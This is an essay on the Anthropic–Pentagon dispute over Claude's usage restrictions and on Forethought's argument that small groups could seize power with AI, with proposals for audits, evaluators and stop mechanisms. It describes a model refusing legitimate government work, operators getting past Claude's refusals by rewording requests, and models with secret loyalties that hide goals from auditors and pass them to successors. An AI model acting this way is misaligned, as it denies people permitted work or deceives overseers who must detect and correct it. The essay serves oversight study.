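In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. In January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to include a similar clause in all its contracts for AI services.

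Amodei said he refused to let Claude fight without human control because it was not yet reliable enough, given how much harm a mistake could do. He refused the surveillance uses, arguing that AI makes possible monitoring that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

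### What the label did

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported this ban. Hegseth's announcement also required Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months.

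The formal designations that followed were narrower. They kept Anthropic out of the department's sensitive computer systems as a contractor or subcontractor. According to MeriTalk, the label stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. A contractor could still use Claude for a civilian client, though lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggest that contractors assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

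The public announcements hurt Anthropic's business far beyond defence work. The Treasury and several other agencies stopped using Claude within days. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company estimated that the measures together would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Yet in April White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos.

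### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the department, also reported in JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. OpenAI accepted the wording Anthropic had rejected and let the department use its models for all lawful purposes. It said it shared Anthropic's two red lines, but the clauses it published limited autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already required human control. OpenAI said the contract fixed those rules as they stood at the time, so later changes to them would not loosen the contract's limits. After public criticism, OpenAI and the department added a ban on intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data.

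OpenAI also kept a technical role. It said its models would run only in the cloud, behind safety filters it controlled, with security-cleared employees involved. These terms made OpenAI better able to see whether the department kept its promises, though the promise on weapons was less strict than the one Anthropic had asked for.

In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety measures "safety theater". OpenAI had just taken his customer, so his opinion is weak evidence. But outsiders cannot easily check OpenAI's more favourable account either.

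### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two statutes. Actions under section 3252 of the defence code can be challenged in an ordinary federal court, but challenges under section 4713, part of a 2018 law on government technology purchases, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

Lin blocked the first designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering covert attacks, not a supplier's open arguments about contract terms. Hegseth had also not explained why milder measures would fail. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, provided the risk assessment, although the department's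 rules assign such assessments to its intelligence office.

The department's explanation changed during the case. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic, which had already sued, submitted evidence that it could not access a model after the department installed it. A week later Michael discussed only the risk that a future version might arrive with hidden flaws. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which Lin also found hard to reconcile with the alleged threat.

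Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth by denying it a hearing beforehand. The ruling left the department free to stop buying Claude.

The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the second designation, and on 25 September it upheld it by two votes to one. Section 4713 is broader than section 3252 because it covers "any person", rather than an adversary, who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. A dispute over an overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would do what the department needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the action, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation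 Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

The difference between the statutes explains only part of the disagreement. Both courts also had to decide whether the government acted because of what Anthropic said or because of what it refused to sign. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the department acted only when negotiations failed. Lin reasoned that the restrictions had been in place for two years without causing trouble, and that the department acted a day after Amodei criticised it in public. The refusal and the criticism came in the same statement, so the timing cannot establish which one prompted the department to act.

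Other evidence is mixed. Hegseth's January order on contract terms supports Katsas's view, because it shows that the department wanted the clause from everyone. Michael's memo supports Lin's, because it lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. On balance, the contract dispute is a good explanation for why the department would stop using Claude, but a much weaker one for why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every military supplier's private business.

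The courts also interpreted some of the same incidents differently. One refusal the department cited involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov. In the dispute over the operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military was using Claude, but Lin noted that Amodei had told the department, before the designation, that Anthropic had no objection.

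On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

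The petition was still pending in late November. Until the court acts, the section 4713 designation keeps Claude out of the department's work. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling as well.

### Should elected officials decide alone?

The department argues from a principle that Anthropic accepts, that elected leaders and their appointees make military decisions. In a statement quoted by CGTN (2026), the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said "military authority and operational control" belong to them and "not a tech company". The department's argument is that the law already limits what these officials may do, so a supplier that forbids something lawful adds a limit that no voter approved, and may leave commanders unsure whether a tool will work. Thayer (2026) adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that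 this uncertainty is worse when the supplier is critical to a mission.

The worry about uncertainty has some basis. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. No commander would want to wait for a company to answer the phone while a missile was in the air. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by agreeing on exceptions in advance or by offering none.

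The premise that the law already sets the limits is the weaker one. No American statute bans autonomous weapons. The main restriction is a department directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a future secretary could rewrite it. The department's lawyers would usually decide first whether a secret use was lawful, and the people affected may never learn enough to sue. A promise to obey the law therefore offers less protection when the customer writes some of the rules and applies them in secret.

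Even if every premise holds, the argument justifies buying from someone else. It doesn't justify punishing the supplier who said no.

### What a supplier may refuse

Anthropic argues that a supplier may decline work, that it knows its model's weaknesses and that the law has fallen behind the technology. The right to decline is well established, although the Defense Production Act shows that it has limits. But Anthropic wanted to sell its model with conditions attached, which is slightly different from declining. AI vendors commonly set such conditions, as Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* notes, but missile manufacturers do not usually choose the targets.

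Anthropic's red line on autonomous weapons is about reliability. As the model's developer, Anthropic knows what the model can do reliably, which gives it real authority, but only until the model improves, and the department can test reliability for itself. The red line on surveillance is an objection to the use itself. Claude might do that work perfectly well, so Anthropic's technical knowledge gives it much less authority there.

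The case for the surveillance limit has to rest on the claim that the law is outdated, and a lawful activity can change in character as it grows. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to assemble one person's movements, purchases and posts from data that brokers sell openly. Covering 250 million adults in a year would take 125,000 analysts, each working 2,000 hours. If a model could assemble each file for ten cents, the same work would cost $25 million. These figures are invented, but they show how the cost of surveillance can protect people even where no rule does.

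Courts sometimes take the scale of surveillance into account. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a long record of a person's phone locations, partly because it reveals much more than a few sightings. But Anthropic was right that the law can lag badly. The ruling came seven years after investigators had obtained the records, and it did not decide whether agencies may buy similar data from brokers, which they have done without warrants.

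This does not mean Anthropic should fill the gap. Nobody elected Amodei, and another owner could use the same freedom to refuse an administration whose politics they disliked. xAI's changes to Grok show how a company can also make a model serve its owner's interests. A company's refusal is also a weak check on government when a competitor will take over the contract the same day. It forces a public argument, which is valuable, but it stops the use only if every capable supplier refuses.

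### Leaving it to Congress

A third position is that Congress should set the limits instead of leaving them to either side alone. A statute would apply to whichever model the department bought, and it could regulate surveillance by its scale instead of the age of the technology. Companies would no longer have to guess which refusals might ruin them. Congress could include the limits in the defence authorisation act it passes almost every year.

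Congress may not act, or it may write a vague rule that the Defense Department then interprets in secret. The president could veto a strict rule. Someone also has to decide which uses are permitted in the meantime, so saying "Congress should decide" can in practice leave the choice to the executive branch.

A reasonable interim rule would let suppliers state narrow restrictions before they sign, and let the department reject them and buy elsewhere. Neither side could change the terms during an operation, and the department could not blacklist a supplier for refusing. Lin's ruling comes close to this. If the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, suppliers will have good reason to drop such restrictions before the department asks. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision also leaves contractors less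 certain about what counts as a risk.

### Enforcing a limit on a classified network

A restriction may have little effect once the department has the model. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov's built-in monitor gave them, and the monitor could not block anything. An installed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down.

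| Means | How it limits use | On a classified network the developer cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The customer promises not to do something | The promise survives, but the developer cannot detect a breach |
| Training the model to refuse | The model declines certain requests | Survives, because it is part of the model |
| Filters and monitoring | A separate system flags or blocks requests | Survive only if the customer runs them and keeps them switched on |
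| Withdrawal of service | The developer stops supplying the model | Fails for the installed copy, works for the next version |

Anthropic's two red lines were in the first row. Lin described them as purely contractual limits that the company had no technical means to enforce. If an analyst had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak, a contractor or the department.

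Trained refusals are harder to remove, but they are unreliable. A model on a closed network has to rely on the user's account of what a task is for. The operators in Malaysia got past Claude's refusals by rewording their requests, and an analyst could likewise ask for one harmless-looking file at a time. The model may also refuse legitimate work, as happened at the Centers for Disease Control. The department tests each version before installing it, so it could reject one that refused too much.

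The D.C. Circuit majority treated the restrictions trained into Claude as part of the security risk. Those restrictions are the only limit that works without the customer's cooperation, and under that reasoning they could help justify excluding Anthropic.

OpenAI's cloud arrangement preserves more of the third row if its filters cover the department's work and its cleared staff can see enough to recognise a forbidden use. It also gives OpenAI more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had, and the department said it feared that power.

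Withdrawal is the slowest of the four. Anthropic could decline to provide a new model, but the old one would keep running, and the department wanted six months to replace it.

The Defense Department could log prompts and actions when a model is put to classified use, and prevent the unit using the model from editing the log. The department's inspector general and cleared congressional staff could then compare the log with the contract without having to show it to the developer. Such a review would protect secrets better than reporting to a company would, and the reviewers would answer to the public. Congress could require this review, but a supplier can only ask for it in negotiations.

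## The argument that a small group could seize power with AI

Anthropic and the Defense Department, in their dispute over Claude, each worried about what the other could do with its share of control. A more extreme worry is that one person at the top of a company, a government or an army could use AI to take over a country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that this could happen even in an established democracy.

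### The premises

The argument starts from the premise that nobody can rule alone. Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies. Forethought argues that this is because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

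The next premise is that AI could replace the people a ruler needs. Forethought describes AI that beats top human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. Forethought estimated that by 2030 a developer could probably run millions or even billions of copies of such a system around the clock.

The last premise is that a few people could end up controlling these systems, and Forethought describes three ways this might happen. In one, AI systems are openly loyal to a leader. A president might order government AI to put presidential instructions first, with minimal checks on whether they are legal. An army might deploy robots hastily, without deciding what they should do if the head of state gives an illegal order.

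A small group could also seize power using AI models with secret loyalties, which appear to serve the institution that uses them but actually work for someone else. An executive at a leading developer is best placed to create such a model, especially after replacing the company's researchers with obedient AI. That AI could build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which could pass it on to their successors, including models later bought by an army.

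The remaining way is exclusive access, in which a few people have much better models than anyone else. They could hack an army's robots or, if the army had none, secretly build their own. They could also use the models to outdo their opponents in ordinary politics.

If all this came true, a plotter would no longer have to win over thousands of people. They wouldn't need the whole army either, because coups have succeeded when a few battalions kept the rest from intervening. Strikes might not work afterwards, since AI could do the strikers' jobs.

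### What already exists and what is a forecast

The premise about cooperation rests on history and is hard to dispute, but the premise about replacement is mostly a forecast. Forethought acknowledged that its argument required AI far more capable than any available in April 2025. AI has improved a great deal since then, but there is no sign that any army can do without its soldiers.

The evidence on secret loyalties is mixed. Researchers had already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. But Forethought considered this kind of deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so since. Automated research is forecast to let one person do it without human accomplices.

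Exclusive access is the part of the argument with the most supporting evidence from 2026. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources were anonymous, but some of the gap can be seen publicly. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 150 years.

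This is still some way from what Forethought describes. At least two companies have such models, many of their employees can presumably use them, and the ability to prove theorems is not enough to overthrow a government. The sources also said that the strongest models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, which should also concern anyone planning a coup. Forethought accepts that a model with hidden goals might help with a coup and then take power itself.

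However, access may soon narrow. According to Mills, people inside and outside the two companies are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. This would keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, but a few executives, and whoever can give them orders, would still have those abilities. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Amodei had gone further in January, when he named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) quotes his example that a company could use its products to "brainwash" its users.

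### Project Prometheus

Forethought illustrates the argument with several short invented scenarios. The one that combines all three kinds of control is set in 2030, when the US government creates Project Prometheus and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to run it. The table breaks this scenario into five steps and adds who could still intervene at each.

| Step | Who could still stop it | What the step assumes |
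|---|---|---|
| The government puts all frontier AI development and computing power under Reeves | Congress, the courts, the companies involved | A national security argument strong enough to overcome their resistance |
| Reeves replaces the human researchers with AI that answers only to him | The researchers, or the officials who fund the project | AI can do almost all AI research |
| That AI makes every later system secretly loyal to Reeves | Outside testers, if they can detect it | The loyalty survives further training and testing |
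| The military adopts drones, tanks and communication networks built on those systems | Military buyers and rival suppliers | No rival is advanced enough to check them |
| Reeves orders robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state | Whatever forces people still control | Those forces are too weak or too slow |

Reeves orders the secret loyalty because he fears that Pentagon officials will turn his work into weapons, and he acts when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict. He doesn't set out to become a dictator, and he could easily believe he is preventing a war.

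The first two steps would be hard to hide from officials, and Congress could refuse to pay for a project that dismissed its last human researchers. From the third step on, outsiders would have to find something that the world's most advanced AI was helping to hide. Measures that take effect before the researchers leave would therefore help much more than better inspections of the finished tanks.

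Any story with this many steps is less likely than it feels. If each step had a 50% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance of all five would be about 3%. At 80% per step, it would be about 33%. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and other routes to a coup don't need all five steps.

### Four objections

Rival developers could make such a plot harder, because if the head of one company tried to seize power, the others could resist with AI of similar strength. Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater with a single developer, but it expects the number at the frontier to shrink because training costs are rising, automated research could turn a short lead into a long one, and a government might merge the companies. It also argues, convincingly, that rivals offer less protection if arms makers all design their products with the same AI, because most weapons could then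 share the same flaw. The frontier had not narrowed to a single leader by late 2026, when Mills reported breakthroughs at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Security services would probably notice a private army, since building one today takes many people and a long time. Armies also test what they buy. Forethought replies that automated factories could work faster and with fewer witnesses. It adds that tests at the time of purchase may come too late if the developer's own AI was compromised earlier and helps its successors to pass. A factory still needs land, power and materials, so the objection is strong against secret armies. It is weaker against secret loyalties, which leave nothing for a satellite to photograph. Even people with full access can be slow to understand what they see. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic behind the Hugging Face break-in in May 2026 but grasped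 its significance only after an audit in July, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?*

The AI might also refuse to take part. Developers already train models to turn down harmful requests, and Forethought wants that training to cover coups explicitly. But in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what is legal, and a model may lack the information to determine who is right. A leader could also use another AI to write a plausible legal justification. Developers keep "helpful-only" versions with few safeguards for their own staff, and refusals would not stop people who can switch to one of those.

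A government could use the fear of a coup as an excuse to centralise control of AI. A president could declare it too dangerous for private companies to hold such models and put them all under one government project, as happens at the start of the Prometheus story. A US congressional commission has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Forethought opposes centralisation unless it is needed to reduce other risks, and wants legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee any central project. It concedes that a single project might race less and protect its models better against theft.

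Forethought also hopes that powerful people will accept limits now, because none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power later. That seems plausible for legislators and most executives, but less so for a sitting president, who has some reason to expect to be in that position.

### Sharing access and dividing authority

Forethought recommends both sharing AI capabilities more widely and dividing the authority to use them. These can have opposite effects. Suppose that anyone who controls a dangerous system has a 5% chance of abusing it, and that one holder's behaviour has no bearing on another's. With a single holder, the risk is 5%. If three holders can each act alone, abuse is avoided only when all three behave well:

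1 − 0.95³ = 1 − 0.857 ≈ 14%

If nothing happens unless all three agree, abuse requires all three to behave badly:

0.05³ = 0.000125 ≈ 0.01%

Sharing access nearly triples the risk, while dividing authority makes it 400 times smaller.

Divided authority also blocks legitimate decisions. If each holder is unreachable or wrongly refuses 10% of the time, requiring all three to agree blocks 27% of good decisions. Requiring any two of the three blocks about 3%, with a 0.7% risk of abuse. Because requiring all three lets any one of them refuse, it suits decisions to start something, such as a large training run, but not an emergency shutdown, which one person should be able to order.

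In practice, the holders are not independent. Three officials may answer to one president, who can replace anyone who refuses. Three companies may have the same investors or fear the same export order. Three auditors may take advice from the same AI model, which could mislead all of them if it had a secret loyalty. Suppose such a shared cause has a 2% chance of corrupting all three holders, while each holder's total risk of corruption stays at 5%.

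| Arrangement | Risk if holders are independent | Risk with a 2% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| Three holders, each able to act alone | 14% | 11% |
| Three holders, any two must agree | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Three holders, all must agree | 0.01% | 2.0% |

Requiring agreement still helps, but the risk is about 160 times what it would be if the signatories were independent. A fourth or fifth signature would barely reduce the risk, because almost all of it comes from the shared cause. Separate funding, fixed terms of office and different AI suppliers would reduce it more.

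The 14% also counts attempts rather than successes, which may overstate the risk of sharing, because other holders with equally good AI might defeat an attempt. In the independent case, sharing among three holders is safer than having a single unopposed holder if the others defeat more than about 65% of attempts. That rate is believable for political strategy, where an opponent with an equally good adviser can respond, but much less so for a new weapon.

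Forethought makes a similar distinction. It would share strategic advice widely and give hacking abilities first to the people who secure critical systems. It would keep military abilities restricted and have several government bodies oversee them.

### Suppliers, written rules and checks for secret loyalties

Forethought recommends that armies use AI from several independent developers, so that one developer's systems can monitor another's and no single hidden loyalty is present in every weapon. This fails if the suppliers all build on the same underlying model. The uncompromised systems must also be able to stop the compromised ones, since a minority of systems could be enough for a coup. Forethought suggests adding a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement.

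The government that buys the weapons can override this arrangement. It can drop an uncooperative supplier or demand identical terms from all of them, as Hegseth did when he ordered that every AI contract include a clause on lawful use. Forethought therefore also proposes dividing command, either by giving each officer a small group of machines or by requiring several people to approve orders to a large group.

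Another safeguard is a model specification, a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave and which it then trains them to follow. Forethought proposes that specifications require models to obey the law and to refuse any help with secret loyalties or with getting around the developer's security. It also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

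Someone still has to interpret these rules when they conflict, and each way of interpreting them gives somebody power. If models follow what the rules' writers meant, the writers can have intentions that nobody else can see in the text. If models defer to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If models rely on the text alone, a clever user can exploit a loophole. Forethought has no complete answer, but recommends testing models and rules on as many strange cases as people and AI can think of.

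The developer can override a specification by rewriting it or by training another version of the model without it. If the developer had to publish every version of the specification, the public could at least see when it was rewritten, as users saw some of xAI's changes to Grok. But nobody outside the company would see a private version of the model made for one executive.

Checks for secret loyalties are meant to close that gap. In what Forethought calls an alignment audit, investigators search a model's internal workings and training data for hidden objectives. Ideally, they also get the training code, its full change history and related logs, because building in a secret loyalty may leave traces there that are easier to find than the loyalty itself.

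Forethought also proposes ways to make it harder to insert a loyalty. Different teams would control different stages of development, several people would review all the code, and a dedicated team would try to sneak a loyalty past everyone else. The developer would store a hash of the finished model's parameters in several safe places, which would expose later tampering but not a loyalty that was already there.

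Auditors would have the most trouble finding an AI's hidden loyalty in the situation Forethought fears, when one developer is far ahead and can hide loyalties better than anyone else can detect them. If auditors used that developer's AI to help, it might have the same loyalty. Senior executives could also override the checks by refusing access or demanding special permissions for themselves. Forethought therefore wants security that holds even against the most senior insiders, though few companies will want to build a system that restricts their own chief executive.

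### Outside evaluators with a desk in the building

Auditors who visit only after a model is finished would miss most of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They would examine training as well as finished models, check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

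The first such team comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the team had begun work. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk staff use, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms are much better than those OpenAI gave the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in.

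Critics had doubts before the terms were known. SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. METR's right to publish addresses part of this criticism, but not the objection about authority, because METR can describe a dangerous decision without being able to stop it.

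Anthropic's other main evaluator is the consultancy Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund evaluators. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold its shares, but Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has an interest in the industry's success even without owning Anthropic shares.

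Anthropic's management could end both arrangements. That would at least be noticeable, particularly because Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

### Named owners, a tested stop and two clocks

*Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026, is about the power to say no, which evaluators like METR lack. Rosenbacke and colleagues write mainly about people losing control of AI, but someone plotting a coup would also need an organisation in which nobody can refuse. They argue that organisations give control away little by little, each time they delegate. They define control as requiring identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to change the outcome, and who are held accountable if they don't.

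They want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public. Who inside the organisation can block a decision, and who is accountable for approving it? Who outside the organisation checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An adequate answer must include a named person, a date and a number that someone else could measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also describe a stop that someone has used, or has tested in front of an independent observer, or state that neither has happened. "We have not yet stopped anything" would therefore be acceptable as part of an answer. "Our safety board reviews every release" would meet none of these four requirements.

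Under the first of the paper's three measures, the organisation records each important decision and names its owner before it acts. The record shows who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. Someone later adds the outcome. The public sees a summary with the owner's name, but only an independent supervisor sees who objected, so a junior employee can object more safely. If things go badly, a review judges whether the decision was reasonable at the time. If people were judged by the outcome instead, they would avoid difficult decisions, as surgeons can keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients.

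AI agents need an entry too, since they may keep running after the person who set them up has left. Each would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs and an expiry date.

The second measure would turn evaluators into supervisors. Bank supervisors can escalate from asking questions to issuing orders, and the bank cannot stop their pay. Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay AI supervisors from a fund that all participating developers contribute to. A concern would go to a senior manager, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. One person who does not report to the chief executive could halt any action on a short published list: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of ability, or letting agents work outside a closed test environment.

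Powers like these do little good if nobody uses them. The Swiss regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad authority over it, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. This is why the paper recommends a stop mechanism that is tested before an emergency.

The third measure is a pair of published clocks. One shows how long a developer took to build a model, and the other shows how long an independent team took to complete a review it defined in advance. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 40 days, and one team needs 60 days to review each. The team can't start until day 40, so by day 240 it has reviewed three models while the developer has built six. The paper calls the unfinished work "review debt". More reviewers could clear some of it by working in parallel, unless they need the findings on one model to understand the next.

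The clocks give a warning but do not measure safety, because a review's length does not show how good it is. Each developer would therefore publish a rule in advance about what reviewers must finish before its next big step. The supervisor would run the clocks, because developers would have an incentive to start the building clock late.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would introduce these measures in stages. A developer could publish its records, clocks and a list of who holds each power without waiting for anyone else. A contract would then give an outsider the power to stop the developer, and a law would eventually make the arrangement permanent. The stops on training and release would bind nobody until enough developers had signed, so the first to sign would not fall behind for acting responsibly. This order is sensible because a developer can easily publish who has the power to refuse, and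 any gap in the list would be obvious.

There is little evidence that the scheme would work. The paper lists fifty older mechanisms, from quarantine to football referees, but its authors chose the examples and say that they illustrate principles without proving anything. Three of the authors also work on tools for this kind of decision review. The authors acknowledge that the scheme assumes somebody has the technical means to shut the AI down, and that with an open-weight model there is no company in which to place a supervisor.

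In Project Prometheus, the measures would help most at the second step, because replacing every researcher with AI would be a recorded decision and a supervisor could refuse to let the new agents work unsupervised. They would help less at the third step, because Reeves would be unlikely to record in a register that he had told the AI to make all future systems loyal to him. To catch that, the supervisor would need a log of Reeves's instructions to the AI that neither Reeves nor the AI could edit.

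A developer can override the first stage by no longer publishing, as xAI apparently did with Grok's prompts. If a contract binds the developer, it could withdraw or move the work to another country. The paper suggests that investors, insurers and cloud companies should refuse to deal with a developer that does this. That would hold back most companies, but not a government project with its own money. A law can bind unwilling developers, but a legislature can repeal it and a president may decline to enforce it.

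### Burnham's Manchester Compact

No country can bind developers in another, so some proposals are international. The last step in Amodei's September plan is for democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. As a small start, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to go much further. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards on frontier AI. A few hours earlier, President Trump had told it that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

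On 30 November Burnham set out a more detailed proposal (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, and will seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is used for good and kept from bad actors. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

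Burnham was responding to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which warned that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). Burnham's central principle, that humans must always retain control over AI, addresses the institute's concern but not Forethought's, because Reeves is human and his robots do exactly what he wants. Incident reports and independent checks would do more to expose someone like him, as long as the experts looked for secret loyalties and misuse by leaders as well as faulty models.

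Burnham also wants elected governments to shape AI's future, but an elected head of state is one of the people Forethought worries about. The compact could address this by requiring each country to share the inspectors' findings with its legislature and courts as well as its ministers, though some G20 members would never agree to that.

Time is another problem, because the Manchester summit is not until November 2027. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) suggests that Burnham's timetable could change dramatically, judging by his first four months in office. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, which would at least give governments something specific to accept or reject.

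Any government could refuse to sign the compact or ignore it afterwards, since G20 agreements are not legally binding. The United States and China matter most because their companies lead the field. Rivals have accepted inspection before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors into missile sites, though missiles are much easier to count than copies of an AI model.

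Countries could also divide authority by treaty instead of only sharing information. Forethought cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain gave up this veto in 1948, when it needed American help and the United States no longer needed its consent.
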